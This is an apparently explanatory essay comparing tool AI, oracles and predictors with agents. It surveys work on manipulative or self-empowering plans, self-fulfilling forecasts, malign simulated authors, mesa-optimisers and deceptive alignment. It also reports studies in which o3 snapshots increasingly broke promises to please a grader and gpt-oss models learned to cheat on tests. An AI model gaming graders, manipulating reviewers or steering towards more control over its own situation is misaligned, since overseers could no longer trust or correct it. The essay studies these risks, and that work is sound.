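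Karnofsky granted that this sounded difficult but said that ordinary programmers solve such problems all the time. Google Maps doesn't reason as he does, and he couldn't understand a dump of its calculations, but he can get what he needs to know from its display. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in a competition to improve Netflix's film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anybody could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

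Language models have since made it easy to produce readable explanations, but they do not use a fixed printing procedure. Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences between its answers are scoring its explanations by how readers react. This makes today's advisory systems closer to the arrangement Yudkowsky warned about than to the one Karnofsky proposed, even when they have no means of acting.

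### A long list of plans

Even if the system's report is honest, the user still has to find a plan worth carrying out. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* considers a superintelligent tool asked to prevent human suffering. In the optimistic picture, it returns two plans, one to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young. The user picks the second, whereas an agent might have carried out the first.

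Armstrong expects a much longer list. It might begin with separate plans to kill everyone with plague, nuclear weapons and tiny robots, followed by many ways of lobotomising everyone, and then mixtures of killing, lobotomising and curing. The good plans might not be on it. He thinks the list would still be valuable, because the user would learn that the scoring rule was wrong and could correct it before anybody got hurt. A few rounds of correction might bring a good plan near the top.

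But this works only if the user can recognise the bad plans, and Armstrong doubts that they would be labelled so plainly. A real plan would consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. Nobody could tell from these steps that the plan ends with everyone dead. The user would have to rely on the tool's summary, and Armstrong concludes that writing good summaries is nearly the entire problem.

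He shows how a reasonable-sounding standard for summaries could fail. If the designers count a summary as good when people in the future would agree with it, a summary would pass if its plan rewired everyone's brains to make them agree. The designers also can't ask people to pick the best of several summaries, because those people don't know what really happens in the plan. The designers could practise on small problems whose answers they know, but success there wouldn't guarantee honest summaries of plans that affect humanity's whole future.

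Armstrong also argues that a tool would favour plans that people find irresistible, including plans to give the tool more power. Whether it would depends on what the program counts as a plan's outcome, an ambiguity that a commenter on Karnofsky's essay noticed. The outcome could be what would happen if people carried out the plan, or what would happen if the computer displayed it. If the program scores plans by the effect of displaying them, a plan that people would reject achieves nothing and scores low, so the search favours plans that people will accept for whatever reason. If it scores plans as if people had already accepted them, being persuasive does not raise a plan's score.

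The first reading doesn't remove all of the pressure. People carry out long plans in stages and may abandon them partway through. If `prediction_function` takes this into account, it will give higher scores to plans that nobody will want to stop, or be able to stop, once they are under way. Designers could set the program to assume that people finish every plan, but its predictions would then be less realistic.

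An advisory tool is safer if it only predicts the results of actions that people propose. The first program that Karnofsky sent Tallinn had two lines, one to predict the result of an action suggested by the user and one to print the prediction. Grace describes a similar tool that takes a person's plan and describes its main consequences. Such a tool selects its outputs for accuracy rather than for their effect on the world, and it never searches for plans, so it cannot come up with a clever plan that would be catastrophic. It would still have to select which consequences to mention. It would also be less useful than a tool that searches for plans, because people would have to come up with a possible cure for cancer themselves before the tool could predict whether it would work.

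### When a person carries out the plan

A dangerous plan is still dangerous when a human carries it out. If an AI tool designs a medicine with a fatal effect that appears after ten years, the medicine will kill patients whether a robot or a pharmacist gives it to them. The same is true of a plan that is meant to cause harm.

Karnofsky accepted this, and in his emails he called the tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about anybody connecting it to a runaway program. He expected that someone greedy and unscrupulous would ask it for superweapons first, and that the first such person to switch one on would probably win. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people check and limit their actions.

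Tallinn added that good intentions might not be enough. A user who asks an ambiguous question could destroy the world by mistake, much as people in stories come to regret their wishes. Karnofsky replied that a wish takes effect at once, while a user can look at a set of instructions and revise the request. His reply holds if the user can see what is wrong with the instructions, but Yudkowsky and Armstrong question whether the user can.

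These concessions narrow Karnofsky's conclusion. Tool mode removes much of the danger that a system will pursue the wrong goal by itself, but it does little to prevent misuse. It could make misuse worse if people come to regard very capable tools as harmless and share them freely. Armstrong objects that tools would be less useful than agents because complex plans often require research and experiments along the way, which an agent can do for itself. Karnofsky would let a tool collect data with less and less supervision as it proved reliable in each field, which would make it more useful but also more like an agent.

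### What human approval gains

Armstrong illustrates how approval can help with a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the population. An agent could start without asking anyone. A tool could not succeed with this plan even if it disguised the instructions, because after two deaths people would become suspicious and stop. Approval therefore protects against plans whose harm people can see in advance or notice in time to stop. Armstrong judges a tool slightly safer than an unrestricted agent. That seems to understate the tool's safety if it scores plans and not reports, because many of the crudest failures would then be easy to see.

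Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to say precisely what people gain by having plans pass through a human being, but had made little progress. Grace identifies one limit in *Superintelligence 15*, where she considers a genie that describes what it is about to do and waits for permission. If the genie already knows that you would hate some consequence, it will avoid it. If it has no idea that the consequence might matter to you, it won't mention it. Asking you helps only when it suspects that you might object but isn't sure. In the burning house, asking would help only if the genie knew that some people treasure their music but didn't know whether this grandmother does.

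Even a reviewer who is good at spotting bad plans can approve more bad plans than good ones if most of the plans are bad. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans, of which 10 are good, and a careful reviewer approves all the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, or about 20. Two thirds of the approved plans are then bad. If 300 of the 1,000 had been good, the same reviewer would have approved 14 bad plans among 314, or fewer than 5%. The protection provided by a reviewer with a 2% error rate therefore depends on how well the tool ranked the plans beforehand.

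Approval becomes a formality when the reviewer would approve almost anything the system might show them. This can happen because the plan is beyond their understanding, because the system chose its explanation to persuade them, or because they don't have time to check the plan. It can also happen after a long run of good advice. Karnofsky proposed automating more of the process once a tool had reliably produced safe plans, as people do with other software. But a good record on plans that people could check is weak evidence about plans they can't check, which are the plans for which they would most need a superhuman adviser.

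## Systems that only predict

A predictor does less than Karnofsky's tool, which searched through possible actions and reported the best one. Developers train a predictor to estimate what is true or what will happen, and they never reward it for bringing anything about. A weather model is a predictor, and so is a language model that has only been pretrained.

A predictor often has to predict what agents will do, but this doesn't make it an agent. A model that predicts the moves in a chess game has to keep track of two players with opposite goals, and its predictions can be just as accurate whichever player wins. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes.

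### Why prediction might be safe

Pretraining scores a language model on how accurately it predicts existing text, which the model's outputs cannot change. Training therefore never rewards it for bringing about one state of the world rather than another. Pursuing instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, does not improve its score.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) adds that a pure predictor has to be myopic, meaning it makes each output the best prediction it can instead of choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. Such a system would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting the behavior of an agent that would.

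Training a system only to predict might still give it goals of its own. Even without goals, a predictor can be dangerous, because people act on its forecasts and some of the things it can predict are dangerous.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the subject, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Later scholars answered that an accurate forecast can still exist. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction".

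*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives real cases of predictions that affect outcomes. The property company Zillow publishes price predictions that affect what houses sell for, and predictions of how severe an illness will be influence treatment and therefore survival. Some forecasts make themselves wrong, such as a traffic warning that sends drivers down another road.

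To see what this does to the safety argument, suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it is 0.3 or higher, enough of them withdraw their money that the bank fails with probability 0.98. Two forecasts are self-consistent, because publishing 0.10 makes 0.10 correct and publishing 0.98 makes 0.98 correct. Their expected squared errors are

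0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.09 for the forecast of 0.10, and

0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196 for the forecast of 0.98.

The second forecast causes the bank to fail and has less than a quarter of the first forecast's error. Neither forecast is a lie, but a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a 10% risk, so anyone who selects forecasters by their accuracy after publication will favour one that causes the failure.

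Developers might unintentionally select a forecaster whose predictions help make themselves come true, for example by running several versions for a year and keeping the one with the best record. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same pressure on a larger scale, since the most predictable futures are not generally good ones. A future in which people have died, for instance, would be easier to predict than one in which they are alive. Readers also can't be relied on to resist acting on a harmful prediction. A depositor who reads that the bank will probably fail is better off withdrawing, even though all the depositors would be better off if everybody left their money in.

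A model trained only on old text has never been rewarded for taking the effects of its predictions into account, because its predictions never affected that text. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that training doesn't rule out this behaviour, since the model was never penalised for it either. How the model will treat those effects when it forecasts the future depends on how it generalises, which is hard to know in advance.

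### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is at least accurate, but this is not usually the case when a forecast affects the outcome. Forecasters are normally scored with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, under which they get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when the forecast influences what happens.

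Take a second bank, whose probability of failure is 0.16 plus one fifth of the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 0.20, since 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20, and its expected squared error is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. A forecast of 0.10 makes the true probability 0.18. Its expected squared error is

0.18 × 0.90² + 0.82 × 0.10² = 0.154.

The false forecast scores better because it makes the bank slightly safer and therefore slightly more predictable, which more than offsets the inaccuracy. This bank benefits, but readers who rely on the forecast will underestimate the risk by almost half.

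Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated rules for how the forecast changes the probabilities. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These are toy models with linear effects, so the figure is only a rough guide to how large the errors might be in practice.

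Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. No proper scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, as if a human forecaster earned millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents for precision near one half. And if several forecasts are self-consistent, as with the first bank, the rule still favours one of them.

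Changing the training procedure works better. Developers can publish a forecast, record what happens, adjust the forecast to fit that record and repeat, instead of searching for the forecast that scores best after publication. For the first bank, if the forecast starts at 0.20, banks fail 10% of the time, so the forecast moves to 0.10 and stays there. If it starts at 0.40, banks fail 98% of the time and it moves to 0.98. The starting point now determines the result, so training doesn't push the forecaster towards the more predictable outcome, but a forecast that starts too high will still cause the bank to fail.

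Accuracy can't be the only requirement for a predictive system. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, no matter how the predictions affect the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. The danger is smaller when only one forecast is self-consistent. In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one participant notes that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise comes true without being a self-fulfilling prophecy. The person replying agrees that perhaps the term should apply only when at least two self-consistent forecasts are possible.

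### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the incentive altogether. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle a question, and it produces an answer.
2. A random device decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer from everybody.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automated system waits to see what happens and scores the answer against it.
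4. If the answer is not hidden, the oracle gets a score of zero and is switched off, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and eager to escape. Even then, it gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because either there is no reader to manipulate or the scoring is already over. This argument holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automated scoring.

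Suppose the newspaper hides one forecast in a hundred, and the first bank has a 0.10 probability of failing when no forecast is published. When the forecast is hidden, a forecast of 0.98 has an expected squared error of about 0.86, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.10. The oracle therefore forecasts 0.10. The other 99 times, when the newspaper publishes the forecast, it keeps depositors calm and remains correct.

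Now suppose that rumours are already circulating, and that without a forecast the bank would fail with probability 0.35. The oracle answers 0.35. The newspaper prints it, depositors panic because the number is above 0.3, and the bank fails with probability 0.98. The oracle had no incentive to cause the failure, and its design prevents it from searching for harmful forecasts, but its answer still caused the failure and was badly wrong once people had read it.

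Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this inaccuracy in an experiment with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the predictions were hidden, the companies earned between 0 and 25. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling: a company's profit became 70% of what it would have earned with the prediction hidden, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct.

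People sometimes want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future dangers hopes people will act on the warning and so prove it false. It also describes a variant that hides the answers only in the world model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

In the original design, the oracle learns only from those hidden answers. If one forecast in a hundred is hidden, the oracle can learn from 100 of every 10,000. Somebody also has to be able to check the hidden answers. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment when its answer is hidden. And if the newspaper responds to a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which everybody has read the second one's answer, which brings the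 problem back.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". This leaves little room for persuasive wording. But people always read the answer, so if the oracle is asked whether the bank will fail and answers "yes", that answer could still cause the failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking this oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it.

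### Predicting dangerous characters

A language model can do harm without forecasting any event. A program produces text by having the model estimate the probability of each possible next word, picking one accordingly, adding it to the passage and repeating. If the passage opens with a kidnapper dictating a ransom note, the likely continuation is more of the note. Some researchers therefore call such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The model need not favor any of them, and may continue a story with the kidnapper's arrest as readily as with his escape.

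This distinction is good evidence that a predictor lacks a single fixed goal, but it does little to protect whoever receives the output. If the network accurately predicts the commands a saboteur would write, and a scaffold runs them, they will sabotage the computer whether or not the network has any preference about the result. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to taking advice from a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. It would be a mistake to trust that person, even though they are only human.

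*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests that some of the deceptive and self-preserving behaviour researchers have documented in recent systems may come from imitating human writing. But developers usually also train these systems with reinforcement learning, so the findings do not show how much of the behaviour comes from prediction alone.

### Getting useful work out of a predictor

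One way to use a predictor safely is to have it predict what helpful people would write. Hubinger and colleagues call this *conditioning*. They treat the training data as the view from a camera pointed at the world, and a prompt as a claim about what the camera has recorded. The model infers what sort of world would contain the prompt and predicts how the text continues.

Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" as a prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution, as an article with that title might. When Hubinger and colleagues added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model at least claimed to present a solution. The added detail had made a more serious document more likely, but not necessarily a correct one. Researchers can condition the model only on what can be observed, and a real solution looks the same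 as one that is merely convincing.

The more impressive a document is, the less likely it is that a person wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, both players would have been human, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a machine. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 produced a short article on the future of AI that ended with a statement that an AI had written it. The model had been fine-tuned, which may have biased it towards producing text that identifies it as an AI, so this single result is only suggestive.

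A predictive model can become dangerous when it is asked for a document that humans are unlikely to write. To use invented numbers, suppose a model assigns a 1% chance to human researchers publishing a full solution to alignment within a year, and a 0.1% chance to a hidden, malign AI already existing and publishing a fake one. Given that such a document appears, the probability that the AI wrote it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If the request is so ambitious that the human chance is only 0.01%, the probability rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. The model will then mostly predict what a malign AI would write to manipulate the reader, which could do damage even if the model itself isn't superintelligent.

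Predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but if they are likely, the system will often be predicting text that they wrote. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method works only in worlds that were going to be safe without it, unless people can use conditioning to rule out such AIs.

### Conditioning the dangerous authors away

Describing a world in which advanced AI is less likely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, can make the problem worse. It lowers the chance that somebody builds a malign AI later, but it doesn't protect against one that already exists, which could fake the news of the disaster too. In the example above, adding a disaster with a 1% chance cuts the probability of the human explanation from 1% to 0.01% and leaves that of the hidden AI at 0.1%, so the AI's share of the total rises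 from 9% to 91%.

Developers could instead train the model only on text from before AI systems wrote much of it, and ask only about that period. The model would then have good evidence that the authors were human, but it would contain less information and could not draw on recent work. Developers could also try to filter AI-written text out of newer data so that the model learns never to predict it. A few missed documents might prevent this, and a superintelligent AI could get around the filter by persuading people to write the text it chose.

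Splitting a project into many short pieces makes it more plausible that humans produced each one. But the pieces have to run separately, because if each result is fed into the next run, the prompt will soon contain years of research that appeared overnight. More runs also increase the chance of at least one failure. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a malign author, the chance that at least one of a hundred runs does so is 63%.

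Avoiding self-fulfilling prophecies requires even stricter conditions. Hubinger and colleagues consider a version of the counterfactual oracle for language models. People promise to ignore a prediction whenever a random number generator produces a certain value, and the prompt states that it has produced that value. The model might still predict a world in which other AI systems anticipate its output and people act on those systems' outputs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the predicted world probably must not contain any powerful AI, malign or not.

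The simplest remedy is to request only work that an ordinary expert might do, since such requests are unlikely to make the model predict a superhuman author. Careful conditioning might make it safe to request anything that some possible group of people could achieve. Beyond that, Hubinger and colleagues expect conditioning to stop being safe, however good the predictor is. Within those limits, they consider it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They are unsure, however, whether a model still counts as a predictor once developers have trained it on people's preferences.

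## Whether a system not built as an agent can become one

Critics of tools and predictors often reply that such systems will turn into agents anyway. They may mean any of three things:

- training could give a system a goal that nobody specified;
- a system that only recommends plans could recommend making itself an agent;
- a user could run a system in a loop that carries out its answers.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, but people who conflate them tend to offer evidence for one as though it supported the others. A goal that arises in training is a property of the network, so finding one requires experiments on training or an inspection of the network's inner workings. Anyone can read a recommendation. The loop is ordinary software, and writing one shows that it works. The remedies also differ, because better training won't stop a customer from writing a loop, and withholding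 permissions won't remove a goal that a model has already learned.

### Goals that nobody specified

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard argument that training can produce such goals. It calls a system an optimiser only if the system searches internally, for instance through possible actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it was the designer who searched through possible shapes and picked one that works.

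A training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that score well. The network it finds might be one too, if it has learned to predict the results of several plans and pick the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, after a Greek word for "below". The argument then goes as follows:

1. On some tasks, a network that searches for good actions does better than one that relies on fixed habits.
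2. Training favours networks that do well, so on those tasks it may produce a network that searches.
3. The network needs an objective to search by. Developers don't write this objective. Training settles on one that happened to produce good behaviour.
4. Many objectives produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.
5. The network may therefore pursue the wrong objective, and do it competently, once conditions change.

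Their example for the fourth step is a system that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the system might head for the furniture.

The first step depends on how varied the task is. Simple rules are enough to play perfect noughts and crosses, so a network has no need to search. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of variety with a formula. Let P be the total selection effort that training can spend, where each unit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Let N be the number of situations that each need their own behaviour, x the searching that the network does for itself each time it runs, and f(x) the effort that training has to spend to build that ability. Training divides whatever is left among habits for all N situations, so the effort behind the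 behaviour in any one situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P = 10,000 and, for simplicity, f(x) = x². The best value of x is then N/2. With 10 situations (N = 10), search contributes 5 units and habits contribute 997.5. With 100 situations, search contributes 50 and habits 75. With 200, training does best by putting everything into the ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it explains why a general-purpose system is more likely to learn to search than a narrow one.

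### Does simplicity favour a hidden goal?

Training tends to favour simple networks, and a procedure for solving any maze can be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. A network might therefore learn to search even if it trained on only one maze. This preference for simplicity can also produce the wrong objective. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury with much less reasoning.

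Other features of training make search less likely to develop. Search takes time whenever the network runs, so a network that has to answer quickly may do better with ready-made habits. Training also improves a network in small steps, so if a partial search procedure is useless, training might never produce a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues raise both points themselves, and in 2019 they were certain that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers.

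Researchers have since found a network that learned to plan, although nobody had programmed a planning procedure into it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers identified plans in its internal activity, intervened on them, and confirmed that they affected what the network did. The planning resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time. This is good evidence for the second step of the argument but no evidence for the fifth. The network also wasn't a predictor, since its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning to play the game.

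A predictor's training doesn't reward having a goal about the world. The predictor may still learn to search for plans, because predicting people often means working out how they would get what they want. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network able to reason about optimisation could reuse the same machinery to optimise. That would let the predictor plan, but it wouldn't give the predictor a goal of its own. Such a goal would take up capacity and computation without improving the next prediction.

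The remaining possibility is that a network has some other goal and predicts well only because good predictions keep the training process from altering it. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. Such a network would score the same as an honest predictor, so a good score can't rule it out. But the score doesn't favour deception either, and an honest predictor is simpler, so deceptive alignment seems less likely in a pure predictor than in a system that developers reward for results. This is an argument about training pressures, and nobody can turn it into a probability.

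*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are not optimisers at all before reinforcement learning, and that developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort, because optimisers of a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. That reason is weak, because systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small share, and training produces them easily.

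If hidden goals do arise in training, developers have to change the training to prevent them. They could keep the tasks narrow, or write the search procedure themselves so that the network is less likely to develop its own. They could also penalise networks for taking a long time to run, which should discourage search. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that this penalty would favour crude substitute goals in any network that searched anyway, because those goals are quicker to compute.

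### A planner that recommends itself

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could give someone is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan can use any resource the person has, including the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing they own. The argument doesn't assume that the tool has a hidden goal.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI tool how to shorten its waiting list without spending more. The best plan that the staff could carry out themselves would cut the list by 20%. Connecting the tool to the booking system and letting it rebook patients day and night would cut the list by 35%. A tool that ranks plans by how much they shorten the list will recommend the connection. It would be misleading to say that the tool wants to be connected, because it has no stake in the connection and would recommend a rival company's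 software if that cut the list by 40%.

The argument depends on what the tool searches through and how it scores the results. A route planner can't recommend that it be made an agent, because it only ranks routes. The hospital's tool can, but that plan would score lower if the scoring rule penalized the risk of losing control of the booking system, and the hospital could still reject it. Armstrong replies that a plan could make the tool an agent without stating this explicitly. A complicated plan might do so as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent built by someone else. Or people might end up consulting the tool about everything and always following its recommendations, which would have much the same effect as making it an agent.

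One commenter objects that a tool told to do some finite task "and stop" won't create an agent to do it, since that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply is that the tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still contain an agent. That seems right, because the instruction limits how long the tool runs but doesn't restrict what it can suggest. At best, the instruction could lead the tool to recommend an agent that also stops when it has finished, and such an agent could do plenty of damage before then.

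A participant defending the argument says that it is easy to construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the main question is how far this carries over to realistic cases. Anyone with a capable planner can investigate this by asking for plans under different scoring rules and counting how many would give the planner more control. Designers can exclude plans that extend the system's own permissions from the search, though they would have to recognise the disguised ones. A tool that only predicts the results of plans people propose doesn't have this problem, unless someone proposes making it an agent.

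Armstrong has a good argument that turning a tool into an agent will often be sound advice, at least by the standard of the goal the user typed in, but he has not shown that a tool would turn itself into an agent unasked. Another commenter asks how to stop people from gradually making a tool more agent-like when each change seems like a good idea at the time, which may be the more practical worry.

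### The loop

A user doesn't need the tool's advice to do this. The whole program can be a few lines long:

```
history = [goal]
repeat:
    action = model(history, "What is the best next step?")
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = run(action)
    add action and result to history
```

On each pass, the program sends the model the goal and a record of everything so far, runs the command the model returns, and adds the outcome to the record. The model only answers one question at a time, and its weights never change. The program supplies the memory, the feedback and the ability to act. If a command fails, the program records the failure and the model can adjust its next answer, so the combined system can pass Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent.

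A pure predictor also works in this loop. The user only has to ask instead what a skilled engineer would type next, and the model then acts as the engineer.

How good an agent this makes depends on the model. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had models measure and stack simulated blocks using a loop of this kind. The weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

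If a model gives useful answers about what to do next, no training method can prevent someone from running it in a loop that carries out each answer and then asks for the next step. A company that runs the model on its own computers can limit how many questions a customer asks, watch for long chains of related requests, and refuse to connect the model to anything important. If it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies other people run.

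### How hard models pursue the goals they get

A model in a loop can try harder or less hard to reach the goal in its prompt. Most measures of goal-directedness mix this up with ability, since a model may fail because it isn't trying or because the task is beyond it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about tests that look only at behaviour. Everitt and colleagues get around the problem by first measuring what a model can do on each part of a task. They then calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with how well it does:

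goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

In one task, the model had to pick two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, to build the tallest possible tower. Picking at random gives about 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow it to average 17.4 cm and it averages 16.8, its score is its gain over random picking divided by the gain its skill would allow, or 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75. The measurements had a typical error of 10%, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements would cut this to 0.2 cm, so a model pursuing the tallest tower would measure each block many times.

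Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. No model scored as fully goal-directed on the tower task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

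The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score probably reflects something stable about them. The score had little to do with ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers.

This is modest evidence against the idea that a capable language model automatically pursues whatever goal someone gives it. It has little bearing on hidden goals, because the score only covers the goal in the prompt. If developers had trained a model to give short answers, it might skip measurements to keep its answers short and appear unmotivated, while pursuing another goal quite consistently. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these models kept making up the simulator's replies. Developers have since trained such models much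 more heavily on outcomes.

### Goals that grow stronger in training

According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as companies train them to be more effective. Testing this requires snapshots of the same model at different stages of training, which outsiders rarely get.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They wanted to know whether a model was doing what its developers intended or whatever it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers had access to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from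 a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability, without any safety training.

They separated the two by training two copies of a snapshot on different sets of invented documents, which changed what each copy believed. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model didn't care about the grader, the two copies would differ less, or would side with the leadership.

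| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of coding style. When the documents described conflicting preferences of two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. If the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, it should have become more responsive to those parties' preferences too.

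Rewarding a model for cheating had a similar effect. Other researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, to exploit flaws in its tests. When Højmark and colleagues tested this version, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

Such cheating is easy to teach. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on programming exercises with exploitable tests. They then gave it new exercises whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Models first trained in good character, including a rule never to game an evaluation, still learned to cheat.

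The o3 result is the best evidence here for a goal that nobody specified, and it fits the pattern of the red doors. Doing what the developers want and doing what the grader rewards earned much the same score in training, and the model moved towards the second. By the causal test, the model seems to have been steering towards grader approval, since its behaviour changed with its beliefs about what would earn that approval. The experiment doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further purpose. It also covers only one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

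### Consistent failures and erratic ones

A system that pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele and colleagues measured how often language models do. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose two machines are each meant to fill bottles with 500 ml. One always puts in 510, so its bias² is 100 and its variance is 0. The other puts in 490 half the time and 510 the other half, which averages 500, so its bias² is 0 and its variance is 100. Both have a total error of 100, but only the first behaves as if it had the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

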